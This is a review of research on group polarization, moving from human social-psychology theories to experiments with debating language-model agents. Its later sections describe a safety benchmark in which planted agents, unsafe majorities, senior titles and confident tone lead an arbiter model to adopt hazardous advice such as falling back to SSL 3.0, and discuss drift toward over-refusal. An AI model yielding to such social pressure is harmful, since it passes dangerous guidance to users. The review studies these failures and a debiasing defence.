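According to social-comparison theory, group members can shift their positions without hearing new arguments. The theory assumes that people want to be at least as good as the average member in whatever way the group values, and think they already are. When discussion shows them that they are only average, they move further in the valued direction to get ahead again. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, quote the psychologist Roger Brown's description of virtue as being "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree".

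Suppose five people who admire boldness are advising Mr. A. Each would tell him to take the new job if it had at least a 5 in 10 chance of working out, and each assumes the others would insist on 7 in 10, so each thinks they are the bold one. When they compare answers and find that everyone said 5, anyone who still wants to be bolder than the others has to say 4. The group has shifted toward risk even though nobody has given a reason for it.

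People do misjudge their peers in this way. Myers, Wong and Murdoch (1971), in *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, asked students at Hope College in Michigan for their own answers and for the average answer they expected from fellow students. On stories where people tend to value risk, the students required odds of success of about 3.4 in 10 but thought others would require about 4.5. On stories where people value caution, they required about 7.2 and thought others would require about 6.8.

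The next step in the theory has weaker support. If people move to regain a lost lead, those who most overestimated their lead should move furthest. Myers and colleagues found almost no such relationship after controlling for how risky each person's first answer was, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.12. Other experimenters have found more support by grouping people by how far their own answer was from the one they thought average or ideal, but Hale describes those results as mixed. He also notes that the misjudgment appears only when people give their own answer before estimating anyone else's, which is awkward for a theory that treats it as a standing belief about oneself.

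Supporters of persuasive-arguments theory interpreted the same misjudgments differently. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* reports two experiments with 122 women undergraduates. It argues that people's own answers are more extreme than those they predict for others because people are surer of their own choices. The second experiment suggested that people admire extreme choices for the good reasons they assume the chooser has.

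### Positions without arguments, and arguments without positions

To test the two explanations separately, Myers and colleagues gave some groups one kind of information and withheld the other. They assigned thirty small groups to three conditions, ten in each. In the first, members told each other their answers and nothing else. In the second, they discussed the arguments for three minutes per story without revealing their answers. In the third, they did both. The researchers measured shift by adding the movement toward risk on three stories that favor risk to the movement toward caution on three that favor caution.

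| What members exchanged | Combined shift (chances in ten) |
|---|---|
| Positions only | 0.33 |
| Arguments only | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.53 |

All three shifts were larger than chance would explain, so people shifted even when they heard no arguments, and even when they weren't told others' positions. Arguments appear to have had a larger effect, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant. Learning positions is unlikely to weaken the effect of arguments, so the low figure for "both" is probably noise from the small number of groups.

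Arguments can reveal the positions of the people making them, so Myers and colleagues asked members to guess one another's first answers. Members who had only heard arguments were off by an average of 2.11 chances in ten, compared with 0.84 for those who had also been told the answers. Guesses about people in other groups were off by 2.39, so the arguments had revealed little. Still, people who heard only arguments corrected their view of the average student, and it is not known whether that correction caused their shift or resulted from it.

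Seeing others' positions without discussing them produces a small shift, perhaps partly because people who have just announced an answer have a reason to stick to it. Hale estimates that in experiments where people answer first and then see others' answers, the shifts are roughly half as large as those after discussion. Myers and other colleagues later avoided this problem by showing participants earlier answers before they gave their own. The participants' answers were more extreme than the ones they had seen, and the difference was about as large as the shift discussion usually produces.

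In 1977 Myers extended this by showing the more extreme answers to a new set of people. They too answered more extremely than the original group, but no more extremely than the people whose answers they saw, so social comparison produced only one shift. This is a single experiment, but it counts against the idea that people who keep trying to outdo one another must become more extreme without limit.

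Burnstein and Vinokur argued that seeing others' positions changes a person's own because a surprising answer makes them think of reasons someone might give it. In 1975 they showed people others' choices and then had them either write arguments about the same story or work on an unrelated one. Only those who wrote arguments about the same story shifted. The result is less decisive than it looks because, as Hale points out, drawing on the critics Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, an unrelated task would also distract people from comparing themselves with others.

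Sanders and Baron also challenged an experiment in which Burnstein and Vinokur had tried to hide members' real positions by telling each group that some members would argue for views they didn't hold. The groups still shifted on all but one story. But 23% of participants correctly guessed that everyone was arguing their true view, and when Sanders and Baron repeated the experiment, they found a shift on only one story out of five. They concluded that both processes contributed, with comparison motivating people to shift and arguments making it easier for them to do so. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977) that comparison was neither necessary nor sufficient for a shift.

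Evenly divided groups distinguish the two theories more clearly because the theories predict opposite results. Under social comparison, opposed factions should move further apart if people want to excel by their own side's standards. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that the factions will move closer together, since most of the arguments new to each faction come from the other. As the previous section described, the factions in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* moved strongly toward each other. They moved less on popular topics, as persuasive-arguments theory would predict if people had already heard the other side's arguments.

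In 1986 Daniel Isenberg combined the results of many such experiments. Stiff and Mongeau (2016), in *Characteristics of Persuasive Settings*, report that the average correlation with group shifts was 0.75 for persuasive arguments and 0.44 for social comparison. Isenberg concluded that there was very good evidence for "two conceptually independent processes", which nearly always occur together outside the laboratory. Arguments had the larger effect, but the two averages come from experiments that manipulated different things, so we can't use them to estimate how much each process contributes to an ordinary discussion.

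Persuasive arguments and social comparison are hard to separate partly because members of a majority often support one another's points. Stiff and Mongeau describe a study of fifteen groups in which majority members did this more than minority members, who spent more time disagreeing. When someone says "That's a good point, I agree" and extends the argument, they give the group another reason and also show that one more person supports the position.

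The balance between persuasive arguments and social comparison probably depends on the problem. Hale proposed that people rely more on others' positions when they find a choice ambiguous. In an experiment without discussion, information about others' answers had a larger effect on responses to ambiguous stories, as he predicted. In a second experiment with discussion, however, group decisions shifted only on the less ambiguous stories. Ambiguity may make people more attentive to one another without making the group's decisions more extreme.

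### Repetition, identity and framing

Both theories concern what people hear from others, but people in a discussion also repeat their own views. Brauer and colleagues put 140 students into groups of four who agreed on five political issues, then had them talk in pairs for one minute at a time. A fixed schedule set how often each student stated an opinion on an issue, from zero to six times, and how often they heard someone else's. Stating an opinion more often made it more extreme. In a second experiment, the effect was stronger when members were told to use one another's arguments than when they were told to avoid repeating them. Some of the shift in ordinary discussions may therefore come from people repeating their own opinions.

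Self-categorization theory instead emphasizes identity. People who think of themselves as members of a group move toward the view they consider typical of it, which can be more extreme than the members' average because it has to distinguish them from outsiders. The theory differs from the others in predicting that changing only the rival group can reverse a shift. The same group should become more cautious when it compares itself with a reckless rival and bolder when it compares itself with a timid one. Hogg, Turner and Davidson reported support for the theory in 1990, after finding that groups converged on riskier norms for risky stories and more cautious norms for cautious ones, but the other theories predict that pattern too.

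A more recent theory starts from a problem with the two main ones, which predict that a group will always polarize if everyone leans the same way and has something new to contribute, or values the same direction. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, tested this prediction with bets on American football. Bettors chose whether the favorite would win by more than the spread, a margin set by bookmakers, and wagered up to $7. The researchers then put bettors who had picked the same side but wagered different amounts into groups of three to discuss the game online.

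*Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (Gabbay, 2019) reports on 198 groups of three, 169 of which agreed on a bet. Groups that backed the favorite raised their bets, while groups that backed the underdog showed no systematic shift. The increase among favorite-backing groups was greater when members had started further apart, and when all three could talk to each other rather than two of them communicating only through the third.

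Gabbay and colleagues explain shifts in group decisions by distinguishing the decision a group has to make from the question its members discuss, which they call the frame. In their example, the decision is how much to bet, but people mostly discuss how likely a team is to win. Under their formula for small bets, someone with the level of risk aversion they assume would bet $1 if they thought the chance of winning was 57%, $3 at 68% and $5 at 75%. In a group of three people with these estimates, the $3 bettor is halfway between the others in dollars, but 11 percentage points from the $1 bettor and only 7 from the $5 bettor. The two higher bettors therefore find it easier to agree, perhaps on $4, and the $1 bettor gives in to the majority. The group moves from an average of $3 to $4 without needing new arguments or a wish to look bold.

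That alone would make both sides raise their bets. The theory attributes the difference to fans finding it easier to discuss who will win the game than who will beat the spread. People who back the favorite mostly agree that it will win and differ over how sure they are. People who back the underdog may disagree about who will win, since some think the underdog will win outright and others think it will lose narrowly. On this question the middle bettor is about as close to one neighbor as to the other, so neither pair has an advantage.

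The experiment is good evidence that a shared leaning doesn't guarantee polarization. It is weaker evidence for the frame-induced theory, because the theory has several components and the researchers developed it to explain this kind of bet. A supporter of persuasive-arguments theory could reply that people backing the underdog had fewer unshared arguments, or that their best unshared arguments favored smaller bets. Testing that would require counting the arguments on each side.

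### What the theories predict for language models

Psychologists developed these theories for people, so applying them to language models requires extra assumptions. For persuasive-arguments theory, the main one is that copies of a model can draw on much the same pool of arguments. If every copy considers all of those arguments before its first answer, reading the others' answers should not change its own. Similarly, Assaad and colleagues' agents hold the same belief whenever they have the same evidence.

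A model mentions only some of the arguments it could produce, and random sampling leads copies of it to mention different ones. Suppose a model can produce six arguments for caution and three for risk, and each answer contains three chosen at random. An average answer has two for caution and one for risk. Three answers together contain about 6.3 different arguments on average, roughly 4.2 for caution and 2.1 for risk. The average lead for caution grows from one argument to about two and cannot exceed three. Persuasive arguments theory therefore predicts a small shift among copies that ends once every argument has been mentioned. It also predicts that a single copy could make the same shift without debate by listing more arguments.

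Larger shifts become possible when agents have different documents, developers or roles. Roles can also determine the direction of the shift, since an agent assigned to look for violations will argue for caution whether or not the case deserves it. A shared background could make copies of a model more permissive. If safety training has taught them all the same reasons to refuse a request, but each thinks of a different innocent explanation for it, pooling their arguments will favor granting the request.

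These predictions assume that an agent counts a repeated argument only once. A model might instead treat the same point from three copies as three separate reasons. In the case where every agent starts with the same two arguments for caution and one for risk, counting each argument three times would raise the probability of caution from 67% to 89% with no new information. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the effect of several paraphrases of one argument with the effect of several different arguments.

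Social-comparison theory predicts that agents will shift their positions when they see one another's positions, or labels such as "senior expert", even if the evidence stays the same. A model needn't want admiration as a person might for this to happen, since training on human writing and human approval could have taught it to respond to positions as people do. Movement toward the majority isn't enough to support the theory, because it may only be convergence. Polarization through comparison requires agents to move past the average in a valued direction. That direction might be caution for a model that has learned to appear harmless, or compliance for one that has learned to appear helpful.

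The table shows what each theory predicts when an agent reads different material before answering again.

| Material from other agents | Persuasive-arguments theory | Social-comparison theory |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar arguments, no verdicts | No shift | No shift, unless the arguments reveal positions |
| New arguments, no verdicts | Shift toward the side they favor | No shift, unless the arguments reveal positions |
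| Verdicts, no arguments | No shift, unless they prompt new arguments | Shift toward the valued side |
| Verdicts with expert labels, no arguments | No extra shift from the labels | Extra movement toward the experts |

Language models allow cleaner versions of the human experiments. Researchers can show positions to a fresh copy that has not yet answered, and can invent those positions while keeping everything else the same. They can also have the copy predict other copies' answers beforehand. If its predictions are accurate, seeing the actual answers adds no new information about where the others stand, and the human version of social-comparison theory would not predict a shift. Arguments still contain clues to their verdicts after the verdicts are removed, so researchers should have another model try to guess each verdict from the edited text, much as Myers and colleagues had students guess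 one another's answers.

Self-categorization theory predicts that agents will judge the same case more strictly if they are told that they belong to a cautious safety team and that a rival team is permissive. Frame-induced theory predicts that the direction of a shift can depend on whether agents discuss the chance of harm or some other question, even when the decision is the same. This theory also requires members who start at different points, because copies that all give the same first answer cannot form an extreme majority.

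Both main theories imply that drift slows over successive rounds, because agents run out of new arguments and already know where everyone stands. If a group kept drifting at the same rate for ten rounds, there would have to be another explanation, such as agents treating repeated arguments as new or becoming more extreme by restating their own views.

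## Whether groups of language models polarize, compromise or stay put

Groups of language models rarely polarize as human groups do. In most recent experiments, the agents keep their first answers or compromise, and the group's average seldom moves further in the direction it already leaned. The main exceptions are two simulations from 2024 and 2025 in which large populations of agents ended at the extremes. Both simulations used older models, and much of what each agent read came from its own side.

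### Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment with agents

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) adapted the experiment in which French schoolboys' attitudes became more extreme after discussion. Four agents start with assigned ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, which average +1.5. They discuss one question until they agree, and then each gives its own rating. If the agents behaved like the schoolboys, the final ratings would average more than +1.5.

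The researchers tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B with eight wordings of the prompts each, making 24 configurations. The average shift was −0.09 points, slightly toward neutral, with a standard deviation of 0.56 between configurations. Most groups compromised, as the group's final average was between 1 and 2 in 21 of the 24 configurations, and so were 69% of individual final ratings. With so few configurations, the true average shift could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.1, so the experiment rules out a large movement toward the extreme but not a very small one.

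Liu and colleagues then tried to produce the missing polarization. They added one sentence to every agent's profile, the text describing the agent, and compared the result with an otherwise identical run. Each sentence expressed one of five mechanisms from research on human groups. They expected conformity pressure to reduce the shift toward the extreme and the other four to increase it. The table quotes or paraphrases one of the five wordings they used for each mechanism.

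| Mechanism | Added sentence | Change in shift (points) | Speaking turns per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 2.5 |
| Conformity pressure | "You would rather not be the one holding the group up." | −0.23 | 2.3 |
| Persuasive arguments | The agent is more easily won over by arguments that are new to it | +0.19 | 2.3 |
| Value expression | The agent prefers giving its real opinion to settling on a middle position | +0.09 | 6.2 |
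| Fact rather than opinion | "This is a question of fact, not of opinion." | −0.03 | 2.8 |
| Involvement | "You care about this question." | −0.08 | 3.8 |

Only conformity pressure had an effect whose 90% interval excluded zero, but the effect of the sentence about novel arguments was nearly as large. The reported variation implies standard errors of about 0.12 for conformity pressure and 0.13 for novel arguments, so chance could easily explain why only one interval excluded zero. Even if the 0.19 effect is real, it would only have moved the average shift from −0.09 to +0.10.

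The value-expression result weakens one explanation for the lack of polarization, which is that the agents barely exchanged any arguments. A supporter of persuasive-arguments theory could reasonably give this explanation for the basic version, where four agents took only 2.5 speaking turns between them. When the agents were told to say what they thought, they talked two and a half times as much, and their ratings still ended near the middle. The explanation remains possible, since more talk doesn't necessarily contain more new arguments.

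The assigned ratings may matter more. A schoolboy who rated de Gaulle at +2 presumably had reasons, whereas an agent assigned a +2 has to make them up. The profile's wording also had a large effect. One version gave a shift of −0.44, so a researcher who used only that version would have reported a marked movement toward neutral.

### Stated agreement and actual answers

Agents often write that they agree with one another, which makes it look as if they have been persuaded. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measured stated agreement separately from the agents' answers. Committees of two or three models debated 50 political and social survey questions that have no correct answer. One set of committees used copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, another used three different GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the third mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with two models from other developers,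 Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling.

Each member first chose one of the survey's options and wrote a paragraph explaining its position. At each turn, it replied to another member's message, reported how much it agreed with that message, and gave its current option and position. The other members saw only the reply.

Stated agreement depended heavily on the instructions. When Qian told members to seek common ground, they reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the committee. When told to stress-test each position, they reported it in 10% to 19%. With no instruction about tone, the range was 65% to 92%. An outside model that judged the text of the replies mostly gave the same ratings, so the members weren't simply mislabeling their replies.

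Group members ended with the option they had started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, so they moved to a more extreme option in at most 7.8%. Some of this stability probably comes from agreement at the start, because a member whose peers chose the same option has little reason to change.

Qian therefore tested how members respond to real opposition. In 300 cases from the mixed committees, Qian privately instructed one member to argue against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The recipients leaned toward disagreement in 76% of their replies, compared with 26% in the ordinary debates. They changed their option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the forced challenge, a difference of about four cases in 300. The debate stopped after the recipient's first reply, so this doesn't show whether several rounds of opposition would make a member more likely to change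 its option.

A member could become less sure of its answer without changing it. Qian could check this for Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling by reading the probabilities they assigned to each option. Both remained almost certain to choose the option they already held. After forced opposition, its probability fell by only 2.5 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B and 3.9 for Inkling. The opposing argument had a clearer effect on how strongly Qwen3.8-27B endorsed the paragraphs it had written earlier to justify its choice. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average endorsement was 6.76 after neutral filler text and 5.54 after the opposing argument. Inkling's fell only from 6.99 to 6.79.

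Stating an answer at all changed the probabilities much more. Qwen3.8-27B gave its eventual choice a probability of 45.9% when the prompt contained only the question, and 93.0% once its own first answer was added. Some apparent conviction may therefore be consistency with text the model has already produced. If a model would refuse a borderline request about half the time, a debate might preserve whichever answer it gave first.

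Members could still change their minds. When members reported strong agreement with a peer who had disagreed with them, they switched options every time in the all-GPT-5.6 committees and 55% of the time in the mixed committees, though the sample had only 55 such turns. One member switched after its peer pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the member had not considered. Members with the same prompt and similar knowledge probably have few such points to offer one another.

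### A jury that could not agree

Participants in Qian's debates didn't have to reach a joint decision, so they had no need to give way. *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) put agents under more pressure by asking for a unanimous verdict. It recreates the film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror in a murder trial gradually persuades the other eleven to acquit. Each of the twelve agents received a character from the film, with biases, a speaking style and arguments to raise. In most runs, the agents also received initial votes, eleven for guilty and one for not guilty.

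The agents voted again every twelve messages. If three successive votes brought no changes, the run ended as a hung jury. This happened in 17 of 18 runs. Each figure in the table is the average number of vote changes per run across three runs.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned initial votes | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| No assigned votes | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Assigned votes, told to keep an open mind | 1.0 | 6.0 |

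The only verdict was an acquittal by Llama-4-Scout agents without assigned votes. Ersoz emphasizes how rarely the agents reproduced the film's ending, but they didn't polarize either. Twelve runs began with an 11 to 1 majority for guilty. Those groups would have convicted if they had moved further in that direction, but all twelve ended without a verdict.

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback. The experiment can't show this because the two models differ in too many other ways, and three runs per condition make the evidence weaker still. A simpler explanation is that an agent told to play a prejudiced or stubborn juror would have to break character to change its vote. The characters kept their biases and arguments when the assigned votes were removed, which may be why removing the votes made no difference to GPT-4o. Both models are well behind the leading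 models of late 2026.

### Simulations that end at the extremes

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) provides the clearest early evidence that agents can become extreme. It used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One hundred agents discussed whether AI should have human rights. They began evenly divided among five positions, from "absolutely must not give" to "absolutely must give". In each of ten turns, every agent read the positions and reasons of five others and then gave its own again.

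Ohagi created an echo chamber by making agents more likely to read others who were on the same side and more extreme. In the stronger of two settings, the formula implies that about 44% of what an agent mildly opposed to AI rights read at first would come from agents who were absolutely opposed, and 10% from supporters. In the weaker setting, the shares would be about 32% and 23%.

With the weaker echo chamber, an average of 99 of the 100 GPT-4 agents ended absolutely opposed to AI rights. With the stronger one, the population split, with 55 absolutely opposed and 45 absolutely in favor. Ohagi calls the first outcome "unification" and only the second "polarization". Psychologists use "group polarization" to mean that discussion strengthens a group's initial lean. Neither outcome quite fits that definition, because the agents' average opinion started at neutral.

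Another experiment does fit that sense. Ohagi started 60% of the GPT-4 agents mildly in favor of AI rights and 10% at each of the other positions, so the group's initial average was 0.5 on a scale where 2 is the most favorable position. With the weaker echo chamber, the whole group ended at 2.

Ohagi's analysis of individual moves suggests how this happened. For GPT-4 in English, an agent's new position was roughly 0.72 times its old position plus 0.53 times the average position of the agents it had read. If agents had only been averaging, the two weights would add up to 1. They add up to 1.25, which implies that a mild supporter who read only other mild supporters would become a stronger one. A straight line fitted to a five-point scale is only a rough approximation, but it indicates that the echo chamber wasn't the only cause of the movement toward the extremes.

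Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents*, let agents choose which of the agents they met to keep as contacts. In their main experiments, 1,000 GPT-3.5 agents tried to persuade one another about party allegiance, gun control and abortion bans. The share of agents with neutral opinions fell from 40% to 22.5% on party allegiance, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, as agents moved into left-leaning and right-leaning camps. The left-leaning camps were larger, which the researchers attribute mostly to the model's political leaning.

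Piao and colleagues then told agents to check that their messages and opinions matched their current position, and to rewrite any that didn't. The camps became similar in size, and the researchers concluded that interaction, rather than the model's bias, caused the polarization. That may be right, but a consistency check is also an instruction to stay on one's own side, so it could have helped keep the two camps apart.

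### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in several respects at once, which makes their results hard to compare directly.

| Study | Agents | Starting opinions | What each agent reads | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 4 | Assigned, neutral or on one side | The group's discussion | Compromise |
| Qian | 2 or 3 | The models' own | Replies within a small committee | Almost no change |
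| Ersoz | 12 | Mostly assigned, 11 to 1 | The whole jury's discussion | Few changes |
| Ohagi | 100 | Assigned, usually spread evenly | Five others, often more extreme ones on its own side | One extreme or both |
| Piao and colleagues | 1,000 | Assigned, 40% neutral | Messages from self-chosen contacts | Two camps |

Newer experiments vary some of these features separately. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) had groups of ten agents discuss subsidies for electric vehicles, usually for 20 rounds. After every round, the agents answered six survey questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 to +1. When all agents started neutral, no group polarized.

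Assigned personas changed this for some models. The researchers gave five agents strongly favorable personas, such as a climate scientist who considers subsidies a moral necessity, and the other five strongly opposed ones. With GPT-4.1, the favorable side became more extreme, moving from 0.67 to 0.91. Gemini 3.7 Flash agents also stayed in two separate camps. Claude Opus 5 agents mostly abandoned their camps, and only 60% ended on the side they started on.

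A control group makes it doubtful that discussion caused GPT-4.1's opinions to move outward. Repeatedly playing a character can evidently make an agent more extreme by itself. In the control group, GPT-4.1 agents with the same committed personas answered the survey repeatedly without seeing messages from peers. Their opinions ended with a standard deviation of 0.85, compared with 0.75 after discussion, so discussion had held opinions closer together. The same problem affects an experiment that gave agents milder personas and told them they belonged to rival groups. The spread of GPT-4.1's opinions rose from 0.47 to 0.58 after discussion, but it rose to 0.60 when agents with the milder personas only answered the survey repeatedly.

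Instructions can also prevent agents from converging. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) placed agents running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max in two communities with opposing opinions. Without special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. When Yang told agents to show confirmation bias, the gap stayed almost exactly the same. None of the models moved further from an opponent's opinion after reading it. Piao and colleagues had reported that contact with the other side could make GPT-3.5 agents more extreme, so this backfire effect may depend on the model or the task.

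Putting like-minded agents together doesn't reliably make them more extreme. Liu and colleagues' agents compromised even when no one started on the opposing side. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024), pairs of Republican agents became more moderate. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found no echo chamber when two agents from the same party debated alone, although attitudes intensified in some debates after a neutral agent joined. By contrast, in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), discussion made members of one-sided human groups more extreme by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

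Group size is unlikely to explain the extreme results. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues doubled both the number of agents and the number of rounds, and found much the same differences between models. When Piao and colleagues gave their agents random or fixed contacts instead of letting them choose, one camp came to dominate, so the two camps seem to have depended on agents being able to seek out their own side.

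Researchers disagree more about whether it matters who talks to whom. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) argues that the outcome depends mainly on how a model updates its opinions and how the prompt is worded. It also found that agents that never changed their opinion disrupted consensus without winning over the others. When one in ten agents was stubborn in this way, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7% for one small model, but the population's average opinion barely moved. Yang found that who talks to whom did matter for models that were open to changing their opinions. The opinions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 agents came much closer together when each agent could read all the others than when it could read only two.

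Models also respond differently to numbers and prose. In Yang's experiments, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved further than the other models toward a single neighbor's numerical opinion, but it barely moved toward a group that argued in prose. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 responded least to a single number and most to the group's prose. A developer who tested only how a single number influences each model could therefore choose the wrong model for a debate.

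The wording of a prompt can affect both how far agents' opinions shift and in which direction. When Ohagi told all the agents that they were stubborn and always thought they were right, their final opinions were almost identical to their first ones. Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, found that populations of agents consistently drifted toward agreeing with the statement under discussion. An earlier version, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), used Mistral and Llama agents and found that reversing the statement didn't change how readily agents accepted one another's opinions. If the same tendency applied to safety decisions, agents discussing the statement "this request is harmful" would drift toward refusing, and agents discussing "this request is harmless" toward complying.

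### The kinds of movement

Agents sometimes change their answers even without seeing what other agents said. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave five GPT-4o agents multiple-choice questions and selected those on which the agents disagreed. They then asked each agent to reconsider without showing it the others' answers, and 37% of the answers changed. The rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% for Qwen3-Plus. These figures are much higher than Qian's, probably in part because Hao and colleagues picked questions on which the model was already inconsistent. The wording of the request also affected the rate. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

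Agents that do respond to one another can compromise near their starting average, all adopt an answer some distance from it, or split into camps. Ohagi's group of mild supporters is the best example here of group polarization. Ohagi's evenly divided agents all ended up opposed to AI rights, but they had no initial lean to strengthen. Their opposition must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the model's own opinion.

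Compromise alone can change a group's safety decisions. Suppose four agents rate the danger of a request at 2, 4, 6 and 9 out of 10, and each refuses if its rating is 5 or higher. Two refuse at first, but if they all settle on their average of 5.25, all four refuse. With initial ratings of 1, 4, 6 and 8, two would again refuse at first, but all four would comply after settling on their average of 4.75. The average rating stays the same in both cases, but an experimenter who recorded only refusals would report a drift toward caution in the first and toward permissiveness in the second.

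## Whether arguments or social cues move language models

To find out whether arguments or social cues move a group of agents, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the other constant. *When Debate Amplifies Risk* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this for safety advice. Its test, SafeConflict-Bias, has 100 questions, each with a fixed set of web passages containing safe guidance, hazardous advice, precautions and irrelevant text. In one question, a database administrator has to keep old software working. A forum post suggests falling back on SSL 3.0, an encryption protocol with a known weakness, while the official standard requires a newer one.

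Mao and colleagues ran every question under seven social conditions. In each run, five agents each receive part of the evidence. They state their positions before seeing anyone else's, challenge one another, and then revise. An arbiter reads the evidence and the whole exchange and decides whether to follow the hazardous advice. The table shows how often the arbiter followed it when every agent ran on deepseek-chat, a general-purpose model from DeepSeek.

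| Social condition | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe minority | 1% | 0% |
| Unsafe majority | 68% | 100% |
| Senior title for an unsafe agent | 14% | 86% |
| Senior title for a safe agent | 0% | 0% |
| Unsafe agents confident, safe agents hesitant | 33% | 100% |
| Both sides equally measured | 0% | 6% |

The same model never adopted the hazardous advice when it read the evidence without a debate, so the passages weren't convincing in themselves. Over-refusal stayed at 0% in every condition. GPT-4o, qwen-plus and Qwen2.5-32B gave similar results. Going from an unsafe minority to an unsafe majority raised their adoption rates by 77 to 100 percentage points, and moving the senior title from a safe agent to an unsafe one raised them by 78 to 98 points. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B, at least, are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

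### Planted advocates and instructed deference

Mao and colleagues gave some agents the hazardous passage and had them argue for it. The experiment therefore measures how an arbiter responds when several agents argue for unsafe content, but not how often ordinary agents would do so without being assigned to.

The majority condition also gives the unsafe side more turns. Each agent speaks three times, so three unsafe advocates take nine of the fifteen turns, while a lone advocate takes three. Three advocates can give more reasons to follow the same passage and repeat each reason more often. Persuasive-arguments theory could therefore explain the result about as well as social pressure could. Giving a lone advocate nine turns, or having three advocates state their verdicts without reasons, would help separate the two explanations.

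In the authority conditions, one agent received a title such as "Senior Systems Architect", and the prompts told the other agents to acknowledge and defer to that agent. The arbiter therefore read a discussion shaped by both the title and the instructed deference, and the 86% reflects their combined effect. The number of advocates on each side was the same whether the senior agent was safe or unsafe, so comparing these two conditions is cleaner than comparing either with the neutral debates, where only one agent argued for the hazardous advice.

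The confidence condition has a similar problem. Unsafe agents wrote with complete certainty, while safe agents hedged as prompted. Hedging carries information as well as tone, since someone who writes that a procedure "may be unsafe" usually has weaker evidence than someone who writes that it is unsafe. An arbiter could therefore favor the confident side because it inferred stronger evidence from the wording.

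SafeConflict-Bias hardly tests pressure toward caution, which is its main weakness as evidence about drift. Two conditions did put social cues on the safe side. In one, four agents with safe guidance or precautions faced a single unsafe agent, and in the other, the senior agent was safe. Neither could lower the adoption rate, which was already 0% in neutral debates. No condition had a majority urging the arbiter to refuse a harmless request. Such a majority might produce over-refusal just as easily, so the 0% over-refusal rate is limited evidence against drift toward caution.

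### The unreadable verdicts at round three

Mao and colleagues also report adoption of the hazardous advice after one, two and three rounds, again with deepseek-chat.

| Social condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unreadable verdicts at round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe majority | 91% | 90% | 23% | 76% |
| Senior title for an unsafe agent | 54% | 47% | 33% | 14% |
| Unsafe agents confident, safe agents hesitant | 83% | 74% | 60% | 25% |

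The fall to 23% under an unsafe majority may not be a real recovery, because 76% of the verdicts at that point were too badly formatted for the scoring program to read, and it counted them as not adopting the advice. Mao and colleagues report no unreadable verdicts in any condition of their main results, even though those debates also used deepseek-chat and had three phases. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

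When the unreadable verdicts are excluded, the majority figures are again consistent with the main results, because 23 of the 24 readable verdicts adopted the hazardous advice. The authority figures still differ: 33 of the 86 readable verdicts (38%) were unsafe, compared with 86% in the main results. Counting every unreadable verdict as unsafe would raise that figure to only 47%. The size of the authority effect is therefore the least certain of the three.

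Mao and colleagues conclude that longer debates increase the pressure to conform. Their main evidence is that under an unsafe majority, the share of verdicts counted as ignoring the precautions rose from 72% to 82% to 95%. But only 24 verdicts were readable at round three, so 95% of 100 verdicts must include many unreadable ones. The same seems to have happened when they warned the arbiter against social pressure, since 81% of verdicts in that test were unreadable and 81% were counted as ignoring the precautions.

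Among readable verdicts, adoption under an unsafe majority stayed between 91% and 96% in all three rounds, while adoption under an unsafe authority fell from 54% to 38%. Most of the effect had evidently appeared by the end of the first round.

### Committing to a view before reading the debate

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy, RiskTrace-Debias, that changes how the arbiter decides but leaves the debate unchanged. The arbiter first reads only the question and the passages, labels each passage as safe, hazardous, precautionary or irrelevant, and commits to an answer. A filter then removes names, titles, expressions of certainty and claims about how many agents agree from the transcript, but keeps the arguments and the evidence they cite. Finally, the arbiter reads the edited transcript and may abandon its first answer only if the debate produced sound evidence that the arbiter had overlooked.

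This takes two extra model calls. It reduced adoption of the hazardous advice to 2% or less in every condition on all four models, without causing over-refusal.

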